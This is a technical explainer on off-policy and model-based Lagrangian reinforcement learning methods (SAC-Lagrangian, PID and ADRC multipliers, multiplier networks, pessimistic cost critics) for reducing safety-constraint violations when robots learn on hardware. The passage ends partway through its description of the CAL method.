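# Off-policy and model-based Lagrangian methods for reducing constraint violations when robots learn on hardware

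## Constrained learning on a robot, and how violations are counted

Off-policy and model-based Lagrangian methods are reinforcement learning algorithms for tasks with a safety limit. They appeal to roboticists because they need fewer steps of real experience than the older standard methods. A robot that learns by trial and error violates safety constraints, for example by bumping into furniture, overloading a joint or falling over. The total number of violations depends on how often they occur per step and how many steps the robot needs to learn the task. Researchers have run most of the relevant experiments in simulation, where a collision damages nothing, so much of what follows about physical robots is inferred from simulated ones.

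### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it receives the state, a description of the current situation, which for a robot might consist of joint angles, velocities and sensor readings. The agent then picks an action, such as a set of motor commands, and receives a new state and a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to reset, and its return is the sum of its rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1* (the opening chapter of an online course) defines the value of a state as the expected return from starting there and following a given policy from then on. A critic is a network that estimates this value, so the agent can judge an action without waiting for the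 episode to end.

The obvious way to make such a learner careful is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever it does something dangerous. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell before training which size of penalty corresponds to which level of safety. With too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one it may learn nothing at all. They proposed to standardise on an older formalism, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Here the environment returns a second number beside the reward, the cost, which is often 1 on a step where the robot breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

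maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_c(π) is its expected cost per episode. The designer now states the safety requirement in a unit that an observer can check, unsafe steps per episode. But the limit applies to an average. A policy that gets through nine episodes without any cost and then spends 250 steps of the tenth in contact with an obstacle meets a limit of 25.

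Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into a single objective with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and minimising over λ can push the objective down without bound. If the policy stays under the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves the plain return. The policy that solves the max-min problem therefore also solves the constrained problem. For example, suppose the limit is 25 and one policy has return 20 and cost 65, while another has return 12 and cost 20. At λ = 0.1 the first policy scores higher, 16 against 12.5, but at λ = 0.5 the second scores higher, 14.5 against 0. The algorithm learns λ during training, raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under.

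Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the constraint soft during learning. The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. It also tends to start near zero, so the agent at first explores almost as if there were no constraint. The published settings for *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used simulated benchmark, include an initial value of 0.001 for several methods.

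### How the methods use their data

An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy just collected. A common example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO-Lagrangian, which applies PPO to the Lagrangian objective, is the usual reference case for claims of greater efficiency. In the version that Ray and colleagues ran on their simpler robots, the policy acts for 30,000 steps without changing. The algorithm then uses that batch to estimate which actions turned out better or worse than expected, in reward and in cost, shifts the policy accordingly, adjusts λ and discards the batch. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the aim as taking the biggest improvement step that the current data allow without going so far that performance collapses.

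The data are discarded because the update estimates how a small change in the policy would affect its expected return and cost, averaged over the states and actions that this policy produces. Once the policy changes, the old batch comes from the wrong distribution. OpenAI's *Algorithms* describes this as giving up sample efficiency (how few environment steps a method needs to reach a given performance) for the stability that comes from directly optimising the quantity that matters. On a robot, this trade-off leads to repeated accidents. If 25 steps in every thousand are unsafe, each batch of 30,000 contains 750 unsafe steps, which are used for one round of updates and then discarded. Ray and colleagues also concluded from their own results that a learner with neither a memory nor a model must keep meeting unsafe events to learn about them.

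Off-policy methods keep their data. They put every transition (state, action, reward, cost, next state) into a store, the replay buffer, and train on random samples from it long after the policy has changed. What makes this legitimate is the Bellman equation, a consistency condition on the critic. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s. Then, on average over next states,

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

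where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the current policy would choose there, and γ a discount factor just below 1. The stored transition supplies s, a, r and s′, and these are facts about the environment whichever policy chose the action. Only a′ depends on the current policy, and the algorithm can compute it without moving the robot. A cost critic works in the same way with the cost in place of the reward, so a single recorded collision can go on teaching. In the off-policy runs of Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast simulated benchmark for safe learning, the algorithm replayed each transition 16 times on average. The weakness is that a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation well and still lead to a poor policy. OpenAI calls the family potentially brittle for that reason.

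Model-based methods go further and learn a simulator. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which the robot collects transitions, the algorithm fits a statistical model to them, and it then uses the model to plan or to improve the policy. The paper's algorithm, LAMBDA, learns a world model that predicts future observations, rewards and costs, and trains the policy on imagined rollouts inside it. For each real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA generates about 12 million imagined steps, in which collisions do no harm. The model still has to learn what a collision looks like and what cost to assign it, and unless the designer supplies that knowledge, it comes from recorded violations. The policy may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which sends the real robot into danger when the model is wrong about where the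 danger is.

### The Safety Gym protocol in hours and violations

Most comparisons in this field go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built. Its robots are Point, which turns and drives on a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a policy at the limit is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million.

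The table shows what these budgets would mean on a physical robot, assuming 50 control steps a second and a policy that stays exactly at the limit from the first step to the last. Fifty steps a second is an ordinary rate, and the simulated robots of Tomilin and colleagues run at 20 to 125.

| Training steps | Unsafe steps at the limit | Time in motion | Time spent in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
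| 1 million | 25,000 | 5.6 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 million | 250,000 | 56 hours | 83 minutes |
| 100 million | 2,500,000 | 23 days | 14 hours |

A run can satisfy its constraint throughout and still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Training for a tenth as many steps, with the same proportion of unsafe steps, would remove 225,000 of them. As and colleagues aimed for roughly this reduction in training steps with LAMBDA, which they trained for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task, and compared with baselines trained for 10 million and 100 million steps.

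Training runs in simulation have meanwhile grown longer. Spoor and colleagues trained each PPO-Lagrangian policy for 35 million steps. Tomilin and colleagues kept the limit of 25 and used 500 million steps, which would take a robot about 116 days of uninterrupted motion at 50 steps a second. Such a run takes minutes on a graphics processor, so researchers working in simulation have little reason to use fewer steps.

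### What the papers measure

Papers report safety in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide which method looks safer.

The cost of the final policy is its average cost per episode after training or near its end. Tomilin and colleagues average it over 128 evaluation episodes, and Spoor and colleagues over the last 5% of training. This measure suits someone who trains in simulation and deploys the result, but it leaves out the whole learning period, which matters when training happens on the robot. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods during training on a task where a simulated humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit. All four ended under the cost limit, but three, including PPO-Lagrangian, had exceeded it earlier in training.

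The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps T. As and colleagues call the same quantity cost regret. A robot at the Safety Gym limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues chose the rate over a plain total because it is easy to read and allows comparison between runs of different lengths, though they called the choice potentially controversial. They conceded that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a much longer run can have a low rate despite a bad beginning. The first weakness matters for PPO-Lagrangian in particular. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, shows the algorithm's cost oscillating widely around the limit over 10 million steps.

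The total number of violations is what the hardware undergoes. When the cost is 0 or 1 the two quantities are tied by an identity:

total violations = training steps × cost rate

Multiplying the cost rate by the number of training steps gives the total number of unsafe steps, or their accumulated severity if the cost is graded, for example by the depth of intrusion into a hazard zone. A method that needs a tenth of the steps therefore has a lower total unless its cost rate is at least ten times as high. Rates alone can mislead. Suppose a learner makes 50,000 unsafe steps in its first million and then settles at 1%. Its cost rate is 5% after the first million steps and only 1.4% after 10 million, but its total has risen to 140,000 unsafe steps. A short run consists largely of early learning, when violations are more frequent, so its rate will tend to look worse than that of a long run even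 when its total is far smaller.

Tomilin and colleagues add a measure that counts only the excess over the limit, averaged over training and expressed as a fraction of the limit. It shows well whether an algorithm keeps to its constraint, but it doesn't fully measure damage, because the run with 250,000 unsafe steps in the table scores zero. Ray and colleagues had argued for counting every cost, since equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

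The step counts in papers are also slightly lower than the number of steps a robot would take. When As and colleagues measured LAMBDA's performance, they ran separate evaluation episodes, ten at a time, and left these out of the training data and the cost rate. That is sound practice in simulation, but on hardware every evaluation episode adds 20 seconds of motion with the same chance of a collision.

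### Unsafe steps and incidents

An unsafe step lasts a fiftieth of a second in the arithmetic above, so one collision can span many unsafe steps. A robot that leans against a pillar for half a second uses up an episode's whole allowance of 25 unsafe steps. The 250,000 unsafe steps in a 10-million-step run could be 10,000 contacts of half a second each or 250,000 separate contacts of one step each, and the cost rate would be the same either way.

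Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that addresses this problem. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of experience and average these values over a phase of training. In one of their simulated navigation tasks, two algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the worst tenth of batches from the last third of training, the longest unsafe stretches averaged about 20% of an episode for one algorithm and 50% for the other. With three training runs per algorithm, the exact figures deserve little weight, but they do show that algorithms with equal cost rates can behave very differently. Whether long stretches are worse depends on the robot. They are worse for a motor that overheats, but not for a gripper that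 strikes a glass, because the first step does all the harm.

Falls distort the count in the opposite direction, making it too low. In many locomotion tasks a fall ends the episode, which leaves less time for cost to accumulate. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Eckel and colleagues found that an on-policy algorithm had a lower cost per episode than an off-policy one early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter. On hardware, such a fall may register as a single unsafe step, or as none if the cost function covers only speed. Unless the designer includes them, the cost signal also omits the impact on the robot's joints and gearboxes and the work of standing it up and checking it for damage.

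## SAC-Lagrangian: learning from stored data with a cost critic and a multiplier

The most direct way to reduce the number of real steps is to keep the Lagrangian objective and replace PPO with an off-policy learner. SAC-Lagrangian does this with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC maximises the expected sum over an episode of

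r + α H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choice of action is in state s, and the temperature α is the weight on that randomness. The entropy term keeps the agent trying different actions for longer. On simulated tasks without a safety constraint, SAC learned considerably faster than PPO, which Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to the large batches that PPO needs on complex tasks. On a robot the randomness also carries a risk, because a policy that acts as randomly as the task permits will sometimes steer into an obstacle by chance. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and the multiplier λ.

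### One training iteration

The robot observes the state s, samples an action a from its current policy and carries it out. The algorithm stores the transition (s, a, r, c, s′) in the replay buffer, where c is the cost. It then draws a random batch, typically of 256 transitions, and updates each network on it.

SAC trains two reward critics, Q₁ and Q₂, towards a temporal-difference target, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation plus an entropy bonus:

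y_r = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

reward critic loss = mean of (Q_i(s, a) − y_r)²

The logarithm supplies the bonus, and a′ again comes from the current policy. The policy tends to choose actions whose value a critic overestimates, and using the smaller of two predictions counteracts this. The bars mark target networks, copies of the critics that move a small fraction of the way towards the originals at each update (commonly 0.5%). They keep the target from jumping every time the critic changes.

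The cost critic has the same kind of target without the entropy bonus, so it estimates the plain discounted future cost:

y_c = c + γ Q̄_c(s′, a′)

cost critic loss = mean of (Q_c(s, a) − y_c)²

The SAC-Lagrangian code in OmniSafe (2023) uses one cost critic in the policy update, while FSRL, another open-source library, creates two. Having two can give some protection when one critic underestimates the cost.

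The policy, or actor, then moves towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost:

actor loss = mean of [ α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) + λ Q_c(s, a) ] / (1 + λ)

The state s comes from the buffer, but a is a new action from the current policy. Because the critics are differentiable, the algorithm can compute how a small change in a motor command would affect the predicted reward and cost, without the robot trying it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing very large policy changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed this rescaling in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

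The temperature has a loss of its own:

temperature loss = mean of [ −α (log π(a|s) + H̄) ]

H̄ is the target entropy, commonly set to minus the number of action dimensions. Minimising this loss raises α when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. The temperature α is therefore a second Lagrange multiplier, which enforces a minimum amount of randomness. It opposes λ when safety requires precise movements, such as in a narrow gap between two obstacles.

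The last quantity to update is λ. Implementations differ both in how they measure the cost and in how λ responds to it.

### Several updates for each real step

SAC separates environment steps from gradient steps, so the designer can choose how much computation to use for each second of motion. With batches of 256, each transition is used in 256 updates on average if there is one update per real step, and in about 13 if there is one every 20 steps.

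Repeated updates on stored data are useful because the critic's cost predictions rise slowly, starting at the collision and moving back through earlier steps. Suppose a robot hits a pillar at step 100 of an episode. The first update on that transition raises the predicted cost of the action at step 100. The prediction for step 99 can rise only after that, because its target includes the prediction for step 100. Further updates on the recorded data raise the predictions for earlier steps in the same way, back to the point where the robot could still have braked, without another collision. By default, FSRL speeds this up by using targets that span two real steps instead of one.

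More updates don't help indefinitely. The targets contain the critics' own predictions, so an error in one prediction spreads to others. Data can correct the error only if the buffer covers similar states and actions, and the actor moves towards the actions that look best, including those that look good only because of a prediction error. Haarnoja and colleagues describe combining off-policy learning with large neural networks as a major challenge for stability. With a constraint, the more often the policy changes between two measured episodes, the less reliable the last measured cost is as a guide to the next policy's cost. Computing time also limits the number of updates. A robot that takes 50 steps a second has only 20 milliseconds per step, unless a separate computer runs the updates in parallel, as it did when Haarnoja and colleagues trained a walking robot.

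### Where the multiplier gets its signal

Ideally, updates to λ would use J_c(π), the current policy's expected cost per episode. Algorithms can only estimate this value, and their estimates fail in different ways.

OmniSafe adjusts λ using measured costs. After a warm-up period, it compares the average cost of logged episodes with the limit. These costs occurred on the robot, but there are few of them, and they arrive late. Spoor and colleagues used epochs of 20,000 steps for PPO and 2,000 steps for SAC. With episodes of 1,000 steps, those epochs supply 20 episodes and two episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the average is about 7 for 20 episodes and about 21 for two, which is nearly as large as the usual limit of 25.

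The alternative is to ask the cost critic, which gives an estimate at every update without waiting for an episode to end. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give the usual form of this multiplier loss for off-policy methods:

multiplier loss = λ × mean over stored states of [ d − Q_c(s, a) ]

with a again sampled from the current policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, has the same objective. The limit d must be in the critic's units. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps has a discounted future cost of about 2.5, not 25, so a designer who enters the episode limit unchanged makes the constraint ten times too loose.

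The harder problem is that the constraint limits the cost from the start of an episode under the current policy, while this loss averages over states that earlier policies visited. Once the buffer holds a million transitions, an epoch of 2,000 new steps makes up only 0.2% of it. If early policies spent time among the hazards and the current one keeps well away from them, the critic may correctly predict a high cost for the old states, and λ then stays high although the robot is already safe. It is more dangerous when the policy has just learned to drive fast through a region that few stored states cover, because the average barely moves and λ can keep falling while the real cost rises.

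Small errors in the critic matter because they accumulate in λ. If the true cost is slightly over the limit and the estimate is slightly under it, every update lowers λ until it reaches zero. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a slight error in the cost value can lead to a completely wrong multiplier, and concludes that off-policy methods are less suited to Lagrangian training than on-policy methods unless something stabilises them.

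Some methods combine off-policy cost estimates with on-policy data. When searching for safer actions, Liu and colleagues shift the critic's estimates by the gap between its average prediction on a batch and the average cost measured in the current epoch. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different remaining episode lengths. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes another method, which trains the policy on-policy and uses an off-policy cost estimate only to update the multiplier, so that the multiplier adjusts faster.

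### Gradient ascent and the lag of the multiplier

The plainest update rule is gradient ascent with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

In theory, the policy should reach its optimum for the current λ before λ changes again. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that training to convergence for every value of λ could take a prohibitive amount of computation, so algorithms update the policy and λ in parallel. They still change λ much more slowly than the policy, as *SafeRL-Kit* does. Stooke and colleagues point out that, as a result, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

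A small example shows the delay. Suppose a robot runs ten episodes per round with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, λ starts at 0, and η is 0.01. Suppose also that each round of policy training changes the number of unsafe steps per episode by 20 × (1 − λ). With no penalty, each round adds 20 unsafe steps. At λ = 1 reward and penalty balance, so the number stays the same, and above that it falls.

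| Round | Unsafe steps per episode | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 53 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 70 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 65 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 52 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 34 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.64 |

The cost passes the limit of 25 in round 2, but λ doesn't exceed 1 until after round 5. From round 2 to round 8 the robot makes 3,750 unsafe steps, although the limit would have allowed only 1,750. Because λ keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, it is twice as high as it needs to be by round 8. The cost then drops to zero and λ slowly falls. In round 17 the cost passes the limit again and rises to a second peak of 50.

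Under this rule, λ is η times the accumulated excess. For λ to climb from 0 to 1 with η = 0.01, the excess per episode, summed over rounds, has to reach 100 unsafe steps. With ten episodes per round, that means 1,000 unsafe steps beyond the allowance. A larger η reduces this amount. In PPO experiments by Stooke and colleagues, faster multipliers shrank the oscillations, but at high multiplier speeds λ swung between extremes and the return fell.

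Liu and colleagues suspect that off-policy methods also oscillate because critics trained mostly on unsafe or borderline behaviour may estimate reward poorly once the policy enters the safe region. To counter this, their algorithm samples nearby actions when the cost critic predicts a violation, picks one with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy towards it. They report that adding this to SAC-Lagrangian led to far fewer violations and smaller oscillations on simulated tasks.

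### PID control

Stooke and colleagues recognised gradient ascent on λ as integral control, a standard technique in engineering in which the controller responds to the accumulated error. Poorly tuned integral controllers oscillate with a lag of a quarter of a cycle, and the table has this pattern: λ peaks as the cost comes back down to the limit. Their rule adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its growth, hence the name PID:

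I ← max(0, I + J_c − d)

λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,previous))

The designer chooses the constant gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to gradient ascent. The derivative term acts only when the cost is increasing, so it can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit and does not slow a decrease in cost.

The proportional term works like friction. Write x for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the cost minus the limit and α for the speed of the multiplier. For an equality constraint in continuous time, gradient ascent then produces the dynamics

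ẍ + A ẋ + α g ∇g = 0

which is the equation of an oscillator with damping A. A proportional term of strength β changes the damping to A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ. The added matrix is never negative, so it can only damp the motion along the direction in which the cost changes.

In the example above, setting K_P = 0.02 and K_I = 0.01 lowers the peak from 70 unsafe steps per episode to 53, and the excess over the allowance from 2,000 steps to about 1,160. The cost then dips to about 20 and settles near the limit, instead of falling to zero. But PID control cannot remove the whole excess. Once the cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral alone holds λ at 1, which still takes a net accumulated excess of 1,000 unsafe steps. Only a better starting value for λ avoids this. Stooke and colleagues offer some help in choosing one with a further rescaling, which weights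 the reward and cost gradients equally at λ = 1 and so makes 1 a natural place to start.

They tested their rules with PPO on Safety Gym. On four tasks, with results averaged over four runs per setting, adding a proportional term reduced the total cost above the limit across a wide range of integral gains. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on TRPO, another on-policy algorithm, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes each had a cost of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary multiplier. FSRL nevertheless uses PID by default for SAC-Lagrangian, with gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1, so two papers that compare against "SAC-Lagrangian" may be using different multiplier rules.

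### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method changes the policy's objective as well as the multiplier. With g = J_c − d and a penalty factor ρ > 0, the policy minimises

−J_r + (1/2ρ) [ max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ² ]

and the multiplier follows

λ ← max(0, λ + ρg)

Where the constraint is active, the objective expands to −J_r + λg + (ρ/2) g², the ordinary Lagrangian plus a quadratic penalty. In its gradient, the cost has a weight of λ + ρg. Round 3 of the example starts with λ = 0.10 and an excess g of 28, so ρ = 0.02 gives a weight of 0.66 before λ is updated.

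The effect resembles that of the proportional term in PID control, a comparison Stooke and colleagues make. The quadratic penalty adds the same damping, but also a term that depends on the curvature of the cost and may work against the damping. In an off-policy algorithm, the quadratic penalty also needs a differentiable estimate of g because it is part of the actor loss, whereas PID control can run on measured episode costs alone. That estimate comes from the cost critic, so if the critic misses a violation, the penalty's fast response is lost too. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the augmented Lagrangian, which it uses to steady training, with a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate.

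### Fixed against automatic multipliers

Automatic rules for adjusting λ cause oscillations, so they are only worth using if a constant λ would do worse. Spoor and colleagues tested this with PPO on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value, and identified the best value for a given cost limit. They then compared that value with gradient ascent and PID control at two cost limits per task. The study took 2,480 training runs.

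The best fixed multiplier varied widely. At a cost limit of 25, it was 0.73 for a robot that pushes a box and 4.33 for one that presses buttons. At a limit of 10, it was 7.95 for the button task. None of the three approaches was consistently best. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost under gradient ascent exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, by at most 11%. It exceeded the limit in 7 combinations with the fixed multiplier and in 7 with PID control. In the worst navigation result, PID control ended at a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10, though with more than three times the return of gradient ascent.

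These results favour gradient ascent, but Spoor and colleagues used only one PID configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. That proportional gain is at least a thousand times smaller than the ones Stooke and colleagues used, so it could have provided almost no damping. Finding the fixed multiplier took 250 training runs per task. On a physical robot, that search would cause far more violations than the multiplier could prevent.

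Their only off-policy evidence is preliminary. They trained SAC with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds on a single task, in which a robot circles inside a bounded area. PPO achieved a better trade-off between return and cost. But the SAC runs made only one update for every 20 real steps, which gives up much of the advantage of a replay buffer, and none used an automatic multiplier. So the result doesn't establish how SAC-Lagrangian compares with PPO-Lagrangian when each is at its best.

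### Disturbance rejection and its off-policy results

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack the oscillation with a more elaborate controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control. The method replaces the fixed target d with a path that starts at the initial cost x₀ and approaches the limit smoothly:

target(t) = d + (x₀ − d) e^(−kt) + (v₀ + k (x₀ − d)) t e^(−kt)

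where v₀ is the initial rate of change of the cost and k sets the speed. An observer, meaning a running estimate of everything that pushes the cost off this path, then corrects λ. The resulting rule has the form of PID control around a moving target, and the algorithm sets part of its gains from the fluctuations it measures. If the robot starts out over the limit, the path permits violations for a while, on the reasoning that an abrupt correction would cause more of them later.

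The experiments cover 12 simulated tasks with five seeds each. They combine the controller with two on-policy algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and two off-policy ones, DDPG and TD3, which resemble SAC but learn deterministic policies. The table gives the results for a racing car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each percentage is the share of training episodes with a cost above 25, and the number after it is the average cost per episode.

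| Algorithm | Data | Gradient ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | on-policy | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| TRPO | on-policy | 64%, 44 | 49%, 31 | 34%, 22 |
| DDPG | off-policy | 71%, 41 | 72%, 40 | 68%, 39 |
| TD3 | off-policy | 75%, 43 | 73%, 42 | 71%, 40 |

The on-policy algorithms gain about 30 percentage points. The off-policy ones gain 3 or 4, which is within the spread between seeds. On the racing car's button task, both off-policy algorithms did worse with ADRC than with plain gradient ascent. The share of violating episodes rose from 76% to 85% for DDPG and from 72% to 84% for TD3. Other tasks show larger off-policy gains, but the paper lists some of those figures under one task in the main text and another in the appendix. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two families. The reason may be that a better-timed λ achieves little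 when it multiplies an inaccurate cost prediction.

On a simulated hopper with a speed limit, the ADRC version of TRPO reduced the share of episodes with violations from 39% under PID control to 1%, but the average reward fell by a quarter.

### A multiplier for every state

A single λ applies the same weight in every state, so it can make a robot too cautious in open space and still not cautious enough next to an obstacle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a neural network λ(s) that outputs a weight for each state. The algorithm, SAC-ALaM, is fully off-policy. Its constraint is stricter than that of a standard CMDP because it limits the predicted future cost from every state instead of the average over episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default threshold of 0.1 corresponds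 to about one unsafe step in a thousand, compared with the 25 that Safety Gym allows.

A multiplier network can oscillate more than a single number. An overshoot in one state spreads to similar states that may be safe, and as the policy moves elsewhere the network can forget penalties that still apply. Gradient ascent on the network's weights makes this worse, since a step in the weights does not produce the intended step in λ(s). SAC-ALaM instead computes the value that the augmented Lagrangian prescribes for each sampled state and trains the network to match it by regression:

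target for λ(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

To estimate the future cost F(s), the algorithm samples five actions, takes the higher of two cost critics' predictions for each, and averages the results. The multiplier network updates only once every 200 policy updates. In between, the quadratic penalty responds to changes in cost, and ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5, while the measured violation stays too large.

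Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared SAC-ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. Plain SAC-Lagrangian oscillated strongly and severely violated the constraint in the button tasks. SAC with PID control was steadier but often had lower return. SAC-ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over tasks and the last 10% of training. The oscillations grew when the researchers replaced only the regression with gradient ascent. In the goal task, the learned multipliers were high around obstacles, and the high region widened as the robot's speed increased, which is appropriate because a faster robot takes longer to brake.

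This is the most relevant of the three studies for a robot that learns from stored data, since most of its comparisons are between methods that all use SAC and differ only in how they handle the constraint. It presents the costs during training as curves and gives no total number of violations. Its proof that the multipliers converge assumes that return is concave in the policy, that cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks represent their targets exactly. Neural network policies do not satisfy these assumptions in general. The quadratic penalty, the multiplier targets and the growth of ρ all depend on F(s), so the method is only as reliable as its cost critics.

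## Why the cost critic underestimates danger, and the corrections

A cost critic overestimates some costs and underestimates others, but training favours the underestimates, which make actions look safer than they are. The actor moves towards actions with a low predicted cost, including some whose cost the critic has underestimated. The critic then uses its predictions for the chosen actions in its own training targets, which spreads the error to other states.

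### How noise becomes bias

Write the predicted cost of an action as Q̂_c(a) = Q_c(a) + ε(a), where Q_c(a) is the true expected future cost and the error ε(a) is zero on average. The lowest prediction can never be higher than the prediction for any particular action, so on average it cannot be higher than that action's true cost. This holds for every action, including the safest one, and therefore

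E[ min over a of Q̂_c(a) ] ≤ min over a of Q_c(a)

For example, suppose several actions have the same true cost and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lowest prediction is on average about 0.56σ below the true cost with two actions and 1.54σ below it with ten. In the critic's discounted units, the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is about 2.5. If all ten actions have a true cost of 2.5, exactly at the limit, and σ is 0.5, the lowest prediction is on average about 1.7, well under the limit.

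A real actor follows the critic's gradient rather than choosing from a list of ten actions. Errors for neighbouring actions tend to be similar, so it has fewer independent chances of finding an action whose cost is underestimated. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the actor pursues a low predicted cost. At λ = 0 the actor ignores cost and this selection stops. The bias is likely to be worst when λ is high, which is usually when the robot has been breaking its cost limit.

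Bootstrapping, which means training a prediction towards another prediction, accumulates the error. Suppose selection makes the predicted cost of the next action too low by b at every step. The target for the current step then contains this b as well as the bias B that the next prediction has already inherited from later steps. In equilibrium

B = γ (b + B), so B = γ b / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, B is 99 times b, so a gap of 0.02 per step could grow to almost 2, against a limit of 2.5. This estimate is pessimistic, since the gap will vary and recorded costs pull the predictions back towards the true values. But the robot often collects the data that corrects an underestimate by taking the dangerous action. Missing data in the replay buffer also makes the errors larger to begin with.

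### Why an offset harms the constraint

A uniform error in a reward critic's predictions doesn't change the ranking of actions or the actor's gradient. A uniform error in the cost critic doesn't change the actor's gradient either, but it does affect a multiplier λ that relies on the critic, because λ is updated by comparing the predicted cost with an absolute limit. If the limit is 2.5 and every prediction is too low by 1, λ settles when the true cost is 3.5. The robot then makes about 35 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25, and the error can't be detected from the critic's output. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same distinction between reward and cost critics for policies that learn entirely from a fixed dataset.

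An implementation that adjusts λ from measured episode costs, as OmniSafe does, avoids this failure. Errors that differ between actions still affect it, because the critic still determines the direction of the actor's updates. A higher λ then pushes the actor harder towards actions that the critic wrongly predicts are safe.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues diagnosed cost underestimation in off-policy Lagrangian methods. They trained SAC-Lagrangian on two simulated tasks and compared the critic's predictions with costs measured by running the current policy for 100 test episodes. The predictions were far too low, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, each check would take 33 minutes of motion with 1,000-step episodes.

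### CAL: a pessimistic estimate from several critics

Wu and colleagues proposed Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which trains E cost critics instead of one. The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where the data are plentiful they should agree, and where data are scarce they may not, so their spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. CAL replaces the predicted cost with an upper estimate:

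Q_c^upper(s, a) = mean of the E predictions + k × their standard deviation

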